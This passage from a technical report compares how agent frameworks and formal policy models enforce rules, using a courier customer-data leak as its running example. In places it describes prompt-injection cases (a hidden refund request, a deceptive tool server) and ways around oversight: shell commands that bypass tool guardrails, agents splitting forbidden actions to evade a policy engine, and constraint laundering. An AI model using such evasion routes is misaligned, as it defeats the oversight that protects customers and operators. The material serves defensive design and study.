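Checks can also fail. If a hook crashes before a tool call, the SDK by default passes the call to the remaining permission steps, one of which may approve it. Developers can choose to block the call instead. A hook that times out does block the call, and the limit is 600 seconds unless the developer changes it. A company that tests only slow hooks could therefore wrongly conclude that a crash also blocks the call by default.

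The other frameworks let developers decide more about where to place checks. In LangGraph, a developer can put a pause inside a tool, so it applies wherever the tool is used. Microsoft lets developers mark a tool as always requiring approval. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) has callbacks that run before a tool call and can skip it by returning their own result.

### What an agent receives in a handoff

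Microsoft's handoff workflows have no central orchestrator. The developer lists the agents and the permitted routes between them, and the framework gives the agents the tool calls they need to pass on control (Microsoft, *A Tour of the Handoff Orchestration Pattern*, 2026). By default, every agent can hand off to every other. In one customer-service example in Microsoft's guide, the developer allows only the returns agent to pass a customer to the refund agent.

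These routes control which agent takes over next, but not which agents receive information. Each agent broadcasts its own messages and the user's messages to all the others. If the data agent in the courier example wrote the table into a message, every other agent would get the home addresses, including any that did not need them. Tool calls and their results are not broadcast, so the mail agent would receive the table without the database query that shows where it came from.

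Claude's subagents receive much less. A subagent normally starts with a single prompt, without the parent agent's conversation, and returns only its final message. Anthropic says this limits the spread of data, but the parent has to include any decisions or details the subagent needs, such as the approval condition. Unless the developer forbids it, Claude can also start a "fork", a subagent that copies the whole conversation so far.

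Anthropic's software also scans a subagent's final message before the parent reads it. If the message imitates one of the system's control tags or the start of a new speaker's turn, the software alters the imitation so that it doesn't work. This protects against one type of false authority, but a plain sentence such as "the manager has approved this" would pass unchanged because the scan doesn't change the wording.

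In CrewAI's hierarchical process, a manager agent assigns tasks to the other agents and reviews their results. The manager could notice the customer table and ask for a new draft, but its review is a language model's judgement, not external enforcement.

### Whether authority can grow

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the term attenuation for the guarantee that authority cannot grow along a chain of agents. If A_k is the authority of the agent at position k, the next agent's authority must satisfy A_{k+1} ⊆ A_k. This applies separately to the data an agent may read, the inferences it may draw, its tools and the actions it may take.

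Their example is a land office whose agents handle citizens' complaints. An attachment to one complaint contains hidden text asking for a refund of 5,000 rupees. The agent that drafts replies treats the text as part of the file and asks another agent to pay. With attenuation, the software checks this request against the drafting agent's own rights. That agent has no right to make payments, so the software removes the payment from the request, and the refund fails even if nobody has recognised the attack.

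Darapaneni and colleagues also calculate how the risk builds up along a chain. Suppose that at each handoff there is a probability ε that the request exceeds the sender's authority. Without attenuation, the probability that an action after k handoffs lies outside the original authority is

P = 1 − (1 − ε)^k.

With ε = 8 per cent, this comes to 22.1 per cent after three handoffs and 48.7 per cent after eight. If attenuation catches 95 per cent of the excessive requests, the figure for eight handoffs falls to 3.16 per cent. A check on the final action that catches 90 per cent of the rest reduces it to 0.32 per cent. These inputs are illustrative and do not come from real systems. The model also treats the handoffs as independent, which would be wrong if one attacker's text influenced them all.

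Claude's SDK provides part of this guarantee. A subagent cannot leave the planning mode of its parent session, and the SDK ignores a setting that would put a subagent into bypass mode on its own. But when the main session is in its default mode, the developer can let a subagent approve file edits automatically, which gives it more freedom than its parent. Subagents also get every tool available to subagents unless the developer lists specific ones. Kelly highlights this default as a risk in *Subagent Permissions Are Inherited by Default*, a post on the software company Waxell's website.

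Attenuation would not have stopped the courier email. The orchestrator needs authority to delegate both database reading and email sending, and each of the other two agents receives only part of that authority. Stopping the email requires checking its contents or where they came from.

### The customer-data rule in two frameworks

Suppose the courier company builds its system with the OpenAI SDK. The orchestrator hands control to the data agent, which fetches the late orders and hands control to the mail agent. The company has attached four checks, all meant to stop customer data from leaving without approval:

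| Check | Does it run? | Effect on the email |
|---|---|---|
| Input guardrail on the orchestrator | Yes | None, because a request for a letter about late deliveries looks harmless |
| Input guardrail on the mail agent | No, because the mail agent is not first in the chain | None |
| Output guardrail on the mail agent | Yes, on its final answer | None, because the email has already gone |
| Tool guardrail on the company's email function | Yes, before the function runs | Can block the email if it recognises the table |

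An output guardrail on the data agent would not run, because the data agent does not produce the final answer. If the company required approval for the email function, the run would pause even after two handoffs, and a person could read the proposed email. If the mail agent also had the built-in shell tool, it could send the table by running a command, which would not trigger the guardrail on the email function.

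In the Claude SDK, the orchestrator is the main agent and the other two are subagents. Suppose the company puts the customer-data check in its approval callback, and a developer later adds the mail tool to the allowed list because staff are tired of approving routine messages. Calls to the mail tool are now approved by the allowed list before they reach the callback, so the table goes out unchecked even though the check is still in the code.

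A hook would run despite the allow rule. It receives the proposed email and the mail subagent's identifier, and it can refuse the call. It would still miss the leak if the company had set it to run only for the mail tool and the agent used a shell command instead. If the hook crashed with the default settings, the allow rule would approve the email. The company needs a hook that covers every tool that can send data and blocks the call if the hook itself fails, along with a sandbox to limit what the agent's own scripts can reach.

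In both frameworks, the check receives the email's text but no reliable record of where that text came from, so it has to detect customer data from the text alone.

### Limits on a run

LangGraph and the OpenAI SDK limit how many steps or turns a run may take. Anthropic lets developers cap how deeply subagents are nested, how many work at once and the estimated spending. According to Kelly, the defaults are three levels of nesting and 20 simultaneous subagents, with no spending cap. A run within these defaults could still become expensive by starting one subagent after another. Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models. It also notes that the software enforces the caps, while an instruction to delegate less only influences the model.

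Microsoft's handoff workflows normally wait for a person when an agent replies without handing off to another agent. An experimental autonomous mode instead automatically sends the agent a message to continue, and developers can limit how many turns it takes this way. Developers also write the condition that ends the conversation. In Microsoft's sample code, the workflow ends when the latest message contains the word "welcome".

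A turn limit guarantees that a run ends but does nothing to ensure that it makes progress. Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, suggest measuring the remaining work, for example as

Φ = unresolved subtasks + pending approvals + active retries.

The software treats an unfinished run as stuck if Φ does not fall over a chosen number of steps. Suppose three subtasks and one approval remain, so Φ = 4, and two agents keep sending a draft back and forth. With a window of ten steps, the software would flag the run after about ten exchanges, while a limit of 100 turns would let them continue for much longer. The measure depends on how well the system counts unfinished work, because an agent that wrongly marked subtasks as complete would appear to be making progress.

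### Pausing, approving and resuming

LangGraph represents a system as a graph whose nodes are steps, such as running an agent or calling a function. When a node pauses for a person's input, LangGraph saves a checkpoint (a copy of the graph's current state) and waits indefinitely. To resume the run, the application sends the person's answer with the ID of the saved conversation.

When a run resumes after a pause, LangGraph restarts the whole node, so any code before the pause runs again. For example, if a node files a complaint on the courier's website and then pauses for approval of the email, it would file a second complaint after the approval. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause or make them safe to repeat.

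Two other programming mistakes can undermine the approval gate. LangGraph pauses by raising an exception, the mechanism programs normally use to report errors. If the developer wraps the approval request in code that catches all errors, it also catches the pause, and the run does not wait. LangGraph also matches answers to pauses by their order within a node. If a node requests approval for an email and then for a refund, but skips the email request after restarting, LangGraph could apply the answer about the email to the refund.

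Prices, stock or the policy itself may change during a long pause, so LangChain recommends reading them again before acting. If the approval happens in another system, developers should check its status there rather than treat the message that resumes the run as the approval.

In the OpenAI SDK, a call that needs approval stops the run and returns a list of pending actions and a saved state from which the run can resume. The SDK accepts the application's answer without checking who gave it. OpenAI's sample code, for instance, prints the name of each pending action and then approves it automatically, which is reasonable in a demonstration. A log entry marked "approved" therefore does not prove that a person made the decision.

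Microsoft's framework can save a workflow to a file and continue it hours or days later. An application built on it can also end a handoff workflow instead of answering an agent's request. Stopping a run in the middle of an action is harder. In the Claude SDK, interrupting a run while a hook is checking a tool call cancels the call. Before version 2.1.208 of Claude Code, which the SDK runs on, the call could go ahead anyway, so a company that relies on a stop button needs to know which version it has installed.

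### Identities and records

The frameworks give agents names or labels, which help a developer follow a run but do not prove an agent's identity to anyone else. For example, Claude's hooks receive an ID and a type for the subagent that makes a call. An outside mail server receives only the login account, which all the agents may share unless the company has set up separate ones.

The OpenAI SDK has built-in tracing, and Claude's SDK stores each subagent's transcript in a separate file. LangGraph's checkpoints can outlast a run if the developer saves them in a database. They are mainly for resuming a run, and LangGraph is designed to let people edit the saved state first. An auditor would need a record of the state before and after the edit.

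None of the four frameworks makes its records tamper-evident, so a company has to sign the records itself or send copies to storage that the agents and their developers cannot rewrite.

The records can also have gaps. Many developers will log tool calls with a hook. If the hook runs in the background, the agent doesn't wait for it, so a failed logging service can leave an action without a record. Anthropic warns that hooks may not run when an agent reaches its turn limit, because the session ends first. Runs that reach the limit are often the ones an investigator would most want to examine.

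### What MCP, A2A and OpenTelemetry leave open

In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) distinguish three protocols and conventions that let software from different developers work together. MCP standardises how models access tools and context. Agent2Agent (A2A) standardises how agent applications communicate when neither can inspect the other's inner workings. OpenTelemetry collects traces, measurements and logs from software, and its conventions for generative AI give common names to operations such as invoking an agent or executing a tool. Sharma and Shah consider each useful but argue that none provides a complete way to run and govern a system of agents.

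An MCP server describes its tools in ordinary language, and the agent uses the descriptions to decide which tool to call. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that a malicious server could describe a harmless tool and supply a harmful one. A server can also mark a tool as read-only. While Claude is planning, its SDK may have a classifier model review calls to such a tool instead of sending them to the developer's callback. The server applies the read-only mark, so a company has to decide whether it trusts that server.

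Neither MCP nor A2A carries the provenance of a message, according to Darapaneni and colleagues. They propose a header with the original agent, the type of source behind an instruction, the number of handoffs and a token for the delegated authority. In the courier example, such a header could mark the table as customer data even after the orchestrator had copied it into a letter. The mark would have to stay with the data when an agent summarised or reworded it, which is difficult because the agent produces new text.

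OpenTelemetry helps a company combine records from several frameworks but does not authorize or block actions. The company still chooses what to record, how long to keep it, who may read it and how to protect it from changes. Even a complete record of calls may not show which ones belonged to a particular delegation. Sharma and Shah propose passing a delegation ID, the original purpose and any policy conditions along with the trace. Their architecture is a draft and they report no performance tests, so it is better evidence of what is missing than of how well their solution would work.

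### Policy layers outside the framework

A company whose policies are tied to individual frameworks would have to write the same rule again for each framework it uses. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* that policies usually sit inside application code or depend on one framework, and that companies should move them to a separate layer. They all work for SuperAgentX AI, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion.

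Their policy engine receives a request q, which states who wants to do what, to which resource and in what context. It applies a set of policies Π and returns

Eval(q, Π) = (d, Γ),

where d is the decision and Γ is a set of obligations. For the courier email, the engine could allow the message on condition that a person approves it and the system records the approval. A plain yes or no could not express that condition. The software that carries out the action still has to fulfil the obligations, and the engine's answer alone does not prove that it did.

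Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is a working example of an external layer. Microsoft (2026) released it as open-source software in April, with integrations for LangGraph, the OpenAI SDK and several other frameworks. Microsoft later described a public preview of version 3.0.0 with nine packages. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*, the policy engine checks every agent action before execution, and 99 per cent of its checks take less than 0.1 milliseconds. Companies can write the rules in YAML or in the policy languages Rego and Cedar, and another package gives agents cryptographic identities. The toolkit could therefore supply policy enforcement and agent identity, two guarantees that the frameworks lack or leave to the developer.

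The policy engine is stateless, so it retains no information about earlier actions. It can refuse an email to an unapproved address using only the request. The courier rule also depends on whether the data came from the customer database and whether anyone had approved sending it. The application has to supply that history with each request.

The toolkit's position in the system also limits what it can enforce. A third-party guide, *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, explains that the toolkit works in the software layer around the agent, not in the operating system, and that the project recommends running agents in separate containers. The guide describes version 3.7.0 as still in public preview, with 992 tests against ten specifications. The tests show that the toolkit behaves as its specifications require, but an agent in a particular company could still have a way around it.

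Other external products can have the same gaps in coverage as the framework. Arcjet tells customers to review hosted tools and handoffs separately because its adapter for the OpenAI SDK does not intercept them. A cloud gateway depends less on the framework because it checks traffic on the network between the agents and their tools. It only covers traffic that passes through it, so the company using it also has to close the other network routes and keep the tools' passwords away from the agents.

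### How published comparisons rate the frameworks

Darapaneni and colleagues compare five frameworks in a table of built-in controls and of what the deployer must add:

| Framework | Built-in controls | What the deployer must add |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Input and output guardrails, tracing, handoffs | Attenuation, checks on actions, a record linking data to actions |
| LangGraph | Checkpoints, pauses, replay | Rules on authority, provenance for saved state, limits beyond the number of steps |
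| CrewAI | Roles, sequential or hierarchical processes | Protection against instructions hidden in agents' backstories, external enforcement, identities |
| AutoGen and its offshoot AG2 | Conversation policies, sandboxed code execution | Linked traces across group chats, attenuation |
| Claude Agent SDK | Permissions, limits on capabilities, controls on trust in MCP | A record linking data to actions, attenuation between agents |

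They conclude that none of the five enforces attenuation at a handoff. The official documentation largely supports this, although Claude's limits on permission modes are a partial exception. Their table's entry on the OpenAI SDK differs somewhat from the current guides. Developers do have to add checks on actions, but the SDK provides tool guardrails and approval gates for this. The table also omits Microsoft's newer Agent Framework, so its AutoGen entry does not reflect what Microsoft now offers.

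Paduraru and colleagues claim more broadly that systems such as AutoGen and LangGraph help developers build and debug agents but typically do not enforce termination, invariants or stable roles. An invariant is a condition that must stay true throughout a run, such as "no customer data leaves without approval". They base this claim on their review of related work, not on tests of the frameworks. The point about termination needs some qualification, because a step limit does force a run to end. The claim holds up better for invariants, because developers generally have to write the checks for these themselves.

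For stable roles, Paduraru and colleagues propose scoring an agent by the share of its actions that its role does not allow. If two of a mail agent's 20 actions are database queries that only the data agent should make, its score is 0.1. In the courier example, every agent would score 0 even though the customer table left the company.

### Should a framework leave policy to the deployer?

Framework developers could reply that these gaps are deliberate, because policy is the deployer's job. The developers of a general-purpose library cannot know which of a company's tables contain customer data, who may approve an email or how much a purchasing agent may spend. Strict defaults could also hinder harmless work and produce so many approval requests that people stop reading them. OpenAI takes roughly this position in its advice on cybersecurity agents, which tells developers to add review and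 enforcement to their own software. An example on OpenAI's website keeps a company's policies in a separate package, which the developer installs for its agents.

The reply is persuasive about the content of the rules but less so about how to enforce them. The company must decide what counts as customer data, but only the framework's developer can apply one check to every built-in tool or automatically narrow delegated permissions. Outside products can add some of these controls, but they may need the framework to expose each action. When Microsoft released its toolkit, it said that the infrastructure for governing agents had not kept pace with the ease of building them.

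Defaults also matter, since some deployers will never change them. OpenAI's input guardrails run alongside the agent unless the developer chooses otherwise, and if an Anthropic hook crashes, the call continues to the next permission step. By contrast, Claude's SDK by default denies calls that need approval when nobody has approved them. Framework developers can set cautious defaults like this without knowing a company's policies.

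Two companies could use the same version of the Claude SDK, one with deny rules, a sandbox and hooks that block on failure, and the other in bypass mode. The documentation is the same for both, so an auditor would need to see each company's settings and then try to send a test record through every tool that can reach external systems.

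## Formal models of policies over a sequence of actions

A check that receives only a proposed email cannot detect whether its contents came from the customer database or whether anyone approved sending them. Three papers from 2026 specify more exactly what information such a check needs and when. Kaptein et al. and Paduraru et al. offer definitions and worked examples but report no experiments. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) also reports a simulation.

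### A policy as a function

Kaptein and colleagues, in a paper published in March 2026, model a run as a path P = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) of steps, each with a type, an input and an output. A step can be a call to a language model, a call to a tool, or a delegation to another agent, which then produces its own path. A person's approval is also a step, so later checks can look for it.

Before each step, software called a policy engine evaluates the policies that apply. A policy j is a function

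π_j(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1],

and its result is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. The inputs are:

- **A**, the agent's identity, along with what the company has registered about it, such as its purpose, owner, tools and risk class.
- **P**, the steps completed so far in the task.
- **s\***, the proposed action. The engine knows its type and input but not its output, because the action has not happened yet.
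- **Σ** (sigma), a record shared across agents, which might show which of them have read which kinds of data.

The function must be deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same result. An auditor who has the stored inputs can then recompute any decision. A language model that reviews emails does not meet this requirement, since it may judge the same email differently a second time. Kaptein and colleagues treat its verdict as another step in the path, so a deterministic policy can take the verdict into account.

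Most policies use only some of the inputs. These are six of the paper's eight examples, which the EU AI Act partly inspired:

| Policy | Result | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent integrity | 1 if the agent's definition differs from the registered version | A |
| Personal-data check | 1 if the agent is about to access personal data and no classification step has come first | P, s* |
| Approval | 1 if a high-risk agent proposes an external action and the path contains no human approval | A, P, s* |
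| Data exfiltration | For an external message, the highest sensitivity of data accessed so far, divided by the maximum | P, s*, Σ |
| Information barrier | 1 if the agent has accessed data on one side of a barrier and the action involves the other side | A, P, s*, Σ |
| Execution bound | A score that rises with the number of steps and reaches 1 at the limit | P |

The engine can check agent integrity once, before the task begins. For the other checks, it can keep a short summary of the path, such as the number of steps, the highest sensitivity level and whether an approval has occurred, so it does not have to reread the whole path at every step.

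### Access control and prompts

Ordinary access control is a special case of this function:

π_access = 0 if the action type is on the agent's permitted list, and 1 otherwise.

The function does not use the path, the contents of the action or the shared record. The mail agent in the courier example has permission to send external email, so the function returns 0 whether the agent sends a thank-you note or the customer table.

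A prompt is not a policy function, because it does not evaluate anything. It might reduce the forbidden emails that the agent proposes from ten in a thousand runs to one, but it would not block the remaining one.

Kaptein and colleagues also distinguish voluntary from enforced compliance. Compliance is voluntary if the agent calls the policy engine itself and could skip the call. It is enforced if the system's design sends every action through the engine before it takes effect, a property called complete mediation. Only enforced compliance supports a guarantee. A company that uses an outside agent service may get logs but be unable to intercept actions, in which case its engine can detect violations afterwards but cannot prevent them.

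### The bank's information barrier

Suppose a bank has an advisory agent for takeovers and a trading agent for share purchases, with an information barrier between the two businesses. The advisory agent reads a file on a pending takeover, then asks the trading agent to analyse the target company. The reply may contain information related to the deal, which the advisory agent would then hold alongside the restricted file, even though each agent used only data it was allowed to use.

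Σ shows that the advisory agent has accessed data on its side of the barrier. When the agent proposes delegating a task to the trading side, the barrier policy returns 1 and the engine can stop the request.

The advisory agent's own path might have been enough in this case, because it contains its read of the deal file. Σ is necessary when the information passes through another agent. Suppose the advisory agent gives a research agent a summary of the takeover, and the trading agent later asks the research agent for news about the same company. The research agent's path contains a message from another agent but no access to the deal file. The engine needs a shared record to connect that message to the advisory agent's read of the file, and the barrier tag must stay attached to the summary.

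How far such tags should propagate is an open problem. Kaptein and colleagues say that sensitivity levels and barrier tags should at least pass from a sub-agent back to the agent that called it. The research agent would also need them to pass from the calling agent to the sub-agent.

Several agents may update Σ at once, and if the tag arrives a moment late, the research agent may already have answered. Kaptein and colleagues accept short delays for most policies but say that the most sensitive barriers may need strict consistency, which would slow the agents down.

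### The courier email in numbers

Suppose the courier company classifies its mail agent as high-risk and keeps one path for the whole task. After 19 steps, the agent proposes sending the letter with the customer table. The task has a limit of 50 steps, and the table has a sensitivity of 3 out of 5.

The engine combines the policies' results into one score:

v = 1 − ∏(1 − π_j).

Each factor 1 − π_j is the probability that the action does not violate policy j. If violations of different policies are independent, the product is the probability that the action violates none of them, and v is the probability that it violates at least one.

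Nobody has approved the email, so the approval policy returns 1. This makes one factor zero, so v = 1 whatever the other policies return. The engine holds the email and asks the account manager, whose approval becomes step 20. The mail agent then proposes the email again.

| | Before approval | After approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 1 | 0 |
| Execution bound | 19/50 = 0.38 | 20/50 = 0.4 |
| Data exfiltration | 3/5 = 0.6 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
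| Combined score v | 1 | 1 − (1 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.76 |

The engine can allow an action, block it and end the task, or "steer" the run, for instance by adding a hint to the agent's context or asking a person. The company chooses the thresholds. Suppose it allows actions scoring below 0.5 and has the engine ask a person about all the others.

With that threshold, the engine would ask the account manager for approval again. The data exfiltration policy ignores approvals, so a second one would only add a step, raising v to about 0.77. The engine would keep asking, and the email would never go out. The company would have to raise its threshold or rewrite the exfiltration policy so that an approval lowers its result.

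Above the individual score is an objective for all the company's agents together:

maximise E[Σ u] subject to E[Σ v_T] ≤ B.

In this formula, each Σ is a sum over tasks. The utility u measures how useful a task's result is, v_T is the score at the task's last step, and B is the company's risk budget. Without the utility term, an engine could meet any budget by blocking all work. Kaptein and colleagues interpret B = 0.1 as tolerating an average of 0.1 policy-violating tasks completing at any moment.

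If the approved email were the last step of its task, its score of 0.76 would be more than seven times that budget. But a step count of 20 and a sensitivity level of 3 are not probabilities that someone is breaking a rule. Kaptein and colleagues call calibration the central open problem. A calibrated policy would return 0.7 only if about 70 per cent of such actions were real violations. Checking this would require many runs that people have labelled as compliant or not, and too few exist so far. Until there are enough, a company can use v to rank actions by how much concern they deserve, but comparing its total with a risk budget means little.

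### When the score is misleading

The product assumes that policy violations are independent. Kaptein and colleagues do not state this assumption, and it will often be false. Suppose one policy returns 0.6 because an email seems to contain home addresses, and another returns 0.6 because the email seems to contain personal data. If the two are always violated together, the chance of at least one violation is 0.6, but the formula gives 0.84. Without independence, the two results in the courier example, 0.4 and 0.6, imply only that the combined probability is between 0.6 and 1.

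Many small scores can also combine to stop an action that no single policy would stop. For example, twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend running a new policy in a log-only mode first. They add that companies with many policies will need tools for finding such interactions, and that these tools do not exist yet.

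The budget counts only the score at the last step, so it can miss an earlier breach. Suppose the company is testing its policies in logging mode, and the unapproved email goes out with v = 1. The agent then saves an internal note as its final step. The note is not an external action, so the approval and exfiltration policies return 0, and the final score reflects little more than the number of steps. Kaptein and colleagues argue that the score already covers the whole path because every policy receives the path as an input. A policy can use the whole path, but it still scores the proposed action, so someone has to write a policy that keeps returning 1 after a breach for the final score to reflect it.

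The opposite can happen when the engine works as intended. When the engine ends a task, the task keeps the score of the step where it ended, so a blocked email would count as 1 against the budget even though no data left the company.

The example policy only requires an approval somewhere in the path, so approval of a different message can satisfy it. If the account manager approved a harmless email to a supplier at step 5, the policy would return 0 when the agent tries to send the customer table at step 20. A stricter policy would have to compare the approved message with the one the agent is about to send.

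The exfiltration policy depends on correct labels. If someone labels the customer table 0 instead of 3, the approved email's score falls from 0.76 to 0.4. Even correct labels can be too coarse, because the policy uses the highest sensitivity level the task has touched rather than the contents of the email. Once the agent has read the table, even a one-line thank-you note to the courier firm scores 0.6.

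Labeling each piece of content would help with the thank-you note. Microsoft's Agent Framework includes a system for this, FIDES, which uses one label for whether the content is trusted and another for how confidential it is. The labels pass automatically through tool calls, and the software applies the policy before a sensitive tool runs, but the initial labels still have to be right.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) expresses rules about past steps in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. It finds that the more discriminating rules depend on parts of the trace that an attacker can write to. For example, an email containing the words "approved by the finance director" must not count as an approval step. The paper therefore treats reliable provenance as a prerequisite for enforcing such rules.

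Finally, the model assumes that the engine intercepts every action, which Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge is a design assumption they have not proved. An agent that can run code might bypass the engine by starting another process or contacting a mail server directly. Even if the engine intercepts the command that runs a script, it may treat twenty actions by the script as one step. The paper proposes restricting code execution or confining it to a sandbox, ideally one that presents each system call to the engine as a separate step.

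*Tether* (2026) illustrates how much the level of detail in events matters. One rule forbids uploading a file that an agent copied from a sensitive list of servers and has not rewritten since. This rule can be stated exactly if the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files. With a general shell tool, each event is a string of command text, so the rule can only approximate its intent.

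An agent might also learn to evade the engine by dividing a forbidden action into steps that each score low. Kaptein and colleagues assumed that agents did not yet do this, but they call the assumption fragile. As a defence, the engine could simulate the next few steps before allowing the current one. This would probably require another model's predictions, which could make the policy's results less predictable.

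### The reference implementation

Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that sells a policy engine it describes as the reference implementation of the paper. Version 0.4.1 still checks each action against the path but changes much of the arithmetic. Its rules pass or fail instead of returning probabilities. By default, the overall score is that of the most severe failure, which avoids the independence problem. A score of 0 allows the action, 1 blocks it, and anything in between produces a warning.

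If the engine cannot load any policies, it allows every step by default, though companies can change this setting. The paper, however, says that blocking is the only acceptable default where regulation requires governance guarantees.

Enforcement also depends on how a developer installs the engine. In Kyvvu's basic example, the agent's program requests a decision from the engine, carries out the step itself and then records it. A refusal raises an error, but the program can catch it and continue. Compliance is therefore effectively voluntary unless the developer puts the call to the engine somewhere the agent cannot avoid, such as inside every tool.

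According to the paper, the implementation observes all of an organisation's agents, so it can enforce information barriers. The documentation for version 0.4.1 describes one engine per agent and a separate, linear history for each task. Rules can use counts that the platform has fetched in advance from other tasks, but none of the 26 built-in rules is specifically for information barriers.

A sample policy in Kyvvu's documentation also shows how easily someone can write a policy backwards. It is meant to require human approval before an agent sends a message after reading customer and product data. It lists five conditions, including the absence of an approval, and joins them with a rule that passes when all five are true. As printed, the policy would allow the unapproved message and block the approved one. The documentation warns against this mistake just above the example. Determinism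 would not help, since the engine would make the same wrong decision every time.

### Trace contracts

Paduraru and colleagues check whether the record of a run satisfies a set of contracts, which are conditions that software can evaluate as true or false. A step contract applies to a single step, for example "the recipient is on the approved list". A trace contract applies to a whole run or to any part of it that starts at the beginning, for example "approval comes before customer data leaves the company".

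Each step's record contains the agent and its role, the action, the result, the contracts checked and the verdict. It also contains provenance links between items, such as a link from a table in an email to the database result it came from.

A run fails if it breaks any trace contract. The method does not combine the contracts into a probability, so it needs no independence assumption. A breach stays in the record, so a run that breaks a contract by sending an email still fails if it ends with an internal note. A true-or-false contract cannot express how serious or uncertain a problem is, but the records can include a separate severity level.

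To find the first violation, the software checks the contracts again after each step. The table applies two possible contracts to the courier example.

| Step | Event | Approval comes before customer data leaves | Handoffs to the mail agent include the approval condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The account manager requests a letter | Holds | Holds |
| 2 | The orchestrator asks for the late orders | Holds | Holds |
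| 3 | The data agent returns the customer table | Holds | Holds |
| 4 | The orchestrator passes on the letter and table without the condition | Holds | Broken |
| 5 | The mail agent sends the email | Broken | Broken |

If the company has written only the contract about approval, the first violation is at step 5 and the responsible agent is the mail agent. If it has also written the contract about handoffs, the first violation is at step 4 and the responsible agent is the orchestrator. The result therefore depends on which contracts the company has written, and it may not identify the original cause.

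Paduraru and colleagues suggest several contract templates. One requires a verification step in the h steps before any action with outside effects. With h = 3, the approval of the supplier's email at step 5 would no longer count at step 20, but an approval at step 18 would, even if it concerned a different email.

A trace contract that breaks when the email goes out detects the leak too late to prevent it. Prevention is the job of a separate mediator Π, which takes the proposed action a and an estimate of the current state s:

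Π(a, s) ∈ {allow, rewrite, block}.

For the courier email, the mediator could remove the home addresses and let the rest through, or turn the email into a request for approval. Rewriting the email can allow a useful task to continue when blocking it would end the task, although the courier firm might need the addresses to trace its deliveries. Under the framework, either a person or a designated software component can give the approval, so a company that wants a person to decide has to specify that.

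Contracts also cover an agent's role. The framework's role-drift score is the share of an agent's actions that its role does not allow, with every forbidden action weighted equally. One unauthorised payment among 200 actions gives a score of 0.005, while five forbidden but harmless lookups among ten actions give 0.5. The score also omits neglected duties, such as citing sources, which separate contracts have to check. It may help detect gradual changes over many runs, but a single unauthorised payment should trigger an alert whatever the score.

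Developers can use the same contracts for testing. The proposed tests search for the smallest disturbance, such as a reworded request or a delayed database reply, that makes a contract fail. The software saves the random seed and the tools' responses so that developers can replay the failure after changing the system. *AgentLTL* (2026) likewise uses one language to check finished traces and to block actions during a run. In its opening example, two runs reach the same correct answer through different sequences of tool calls, which a test of the answer alone would miss.

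### Rules and records across several agents

Besanson's SARC, short for State, Action Space, Reward and Constraints, says more about what happens to a rule when one agent delegates to another. Every constraint has to name its source, its class, the condition to check, the place to check it and the response. Hard constraints forbid an action, soft constraints attach a cost to it, and escalation constraints send it to a person. The software can apply them at four points:

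- A pre-action gate checks an action before it starts.
- An action-time monitor watches an action in progress and can interrupt it.
- A post-action auditor checks the result before the agent's next step.
- An escalation router sends an action to a person and returns the decision.

An escalation constraint also sets a time limit, after which the system refuses the action. In one example, a purchase of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a manager. Besanson describes SARC and the path-policy model as largely complementary, because an engine could evaluate path policies at any of these points.

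When an agent calls another agent, the second agent inherits the caller's constraints. This prevents what Besanson calls constraint laundering, in which an agent gets around a rule by passing the work to an agent without that rule. Sometimes the receiving agent lacks the information to apply an inherited constraint. If someone declared constraint c at level i of the chain and the action takes place at level j, the system checks it at level

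j′ = max{k ∈ [i, j] : c is decidable at level k},

which is the level closest to the action that has the necessary information.

In the courier example, let the account manager be level 0, the orchestrator level 1 and the mail agent level 2. The company has declared the customer-data rule at level 1. The mail agent cannot tell where the table came from, but the orchestrator received it directly from the data agent, so the system checks the rule at level 1, before the handoff. This would stop the leak, but the check only covers what the orchestrator hands over, and the mail agent could still add something to the email afterwards.

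SARC also requires each action to stay within the authority that everyone in the chain shares, similar to the attenuation Darapaneni and colleagues propose. A tool must respect that narrower authority rather than rely on the mail agent's own login.

The trace of such a run is a tree. The orchestrator's record branches into records for the data agent and the mail agent, which branch again if those agents call others. The record of each action lists the chain of people and agents behind it, the agent that chose it, the agent that carried it out, the tool, the authority and the constraints checked. The orchestrator is not allowed to replace a worker's record with a summary. An auditor could therefore see that, on behalf of the account manager, the orchestrator chose to send the courier email and the mail agent sent it.

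The tree shows who delegated to whom, but not where information went. The customer table came from one branch and left the company through another. The provenance links that Paduraru and colleagues propose would connect the two branches, so a company would benefit from keeping both the tree and the links.

Besanson also built a program that compares a trace with the declared constraints. It checks whether the trace covers every applicable constraint, whether each check happened at a suitable point, whether the response matched the declared one, and whether the chain of authority is valid. The program does not need access to the language model. It cannot detect an action missing from the trace, and it would approve a run that followed a badly written rule.

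SARC's simulation has a purchasing agent place 1,000 orders per episode, repeated with 50 random seeds. When the company only audited orders afterwards, an average of 26.8 orders above €50,000 went through without the required approval. SARC, simple workflow rules and an ordinary policy engine each reduced this to zero. SARC did much better than the ordinary engine on a spending limit, with 98.8 breaches compared with 937.1. Besanson attributes this difference to SARC's instruction to slow down spending, and expects that the ordinary engine would improve similarly if it had one.

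The result of zero forbidden orders also depends on perfect checks. When the checks missed 10 per cent of violations and enforcement failed 5 per cent of the time, 3.66 forbidden orders went through per episode. A hand calculation gives about 3.9 (26.8 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.95)), so the simulation's results mostly follow from its assumptions. The 21-millisecond delay per step was also chosen as an input, not measured.

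SARC sent about 160 orders per episode to a person. At an assumed six minutes each, that is 16 hours of work for every 1,000 orders processed. Besanson has not yet connected the design to an agent framework such as LangGraph or tested it against attacks. The purchasing simulation also does not test the rules for inheritance and shared authority between agents.

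## Experiments on policy adherence, with and without outside enforcement

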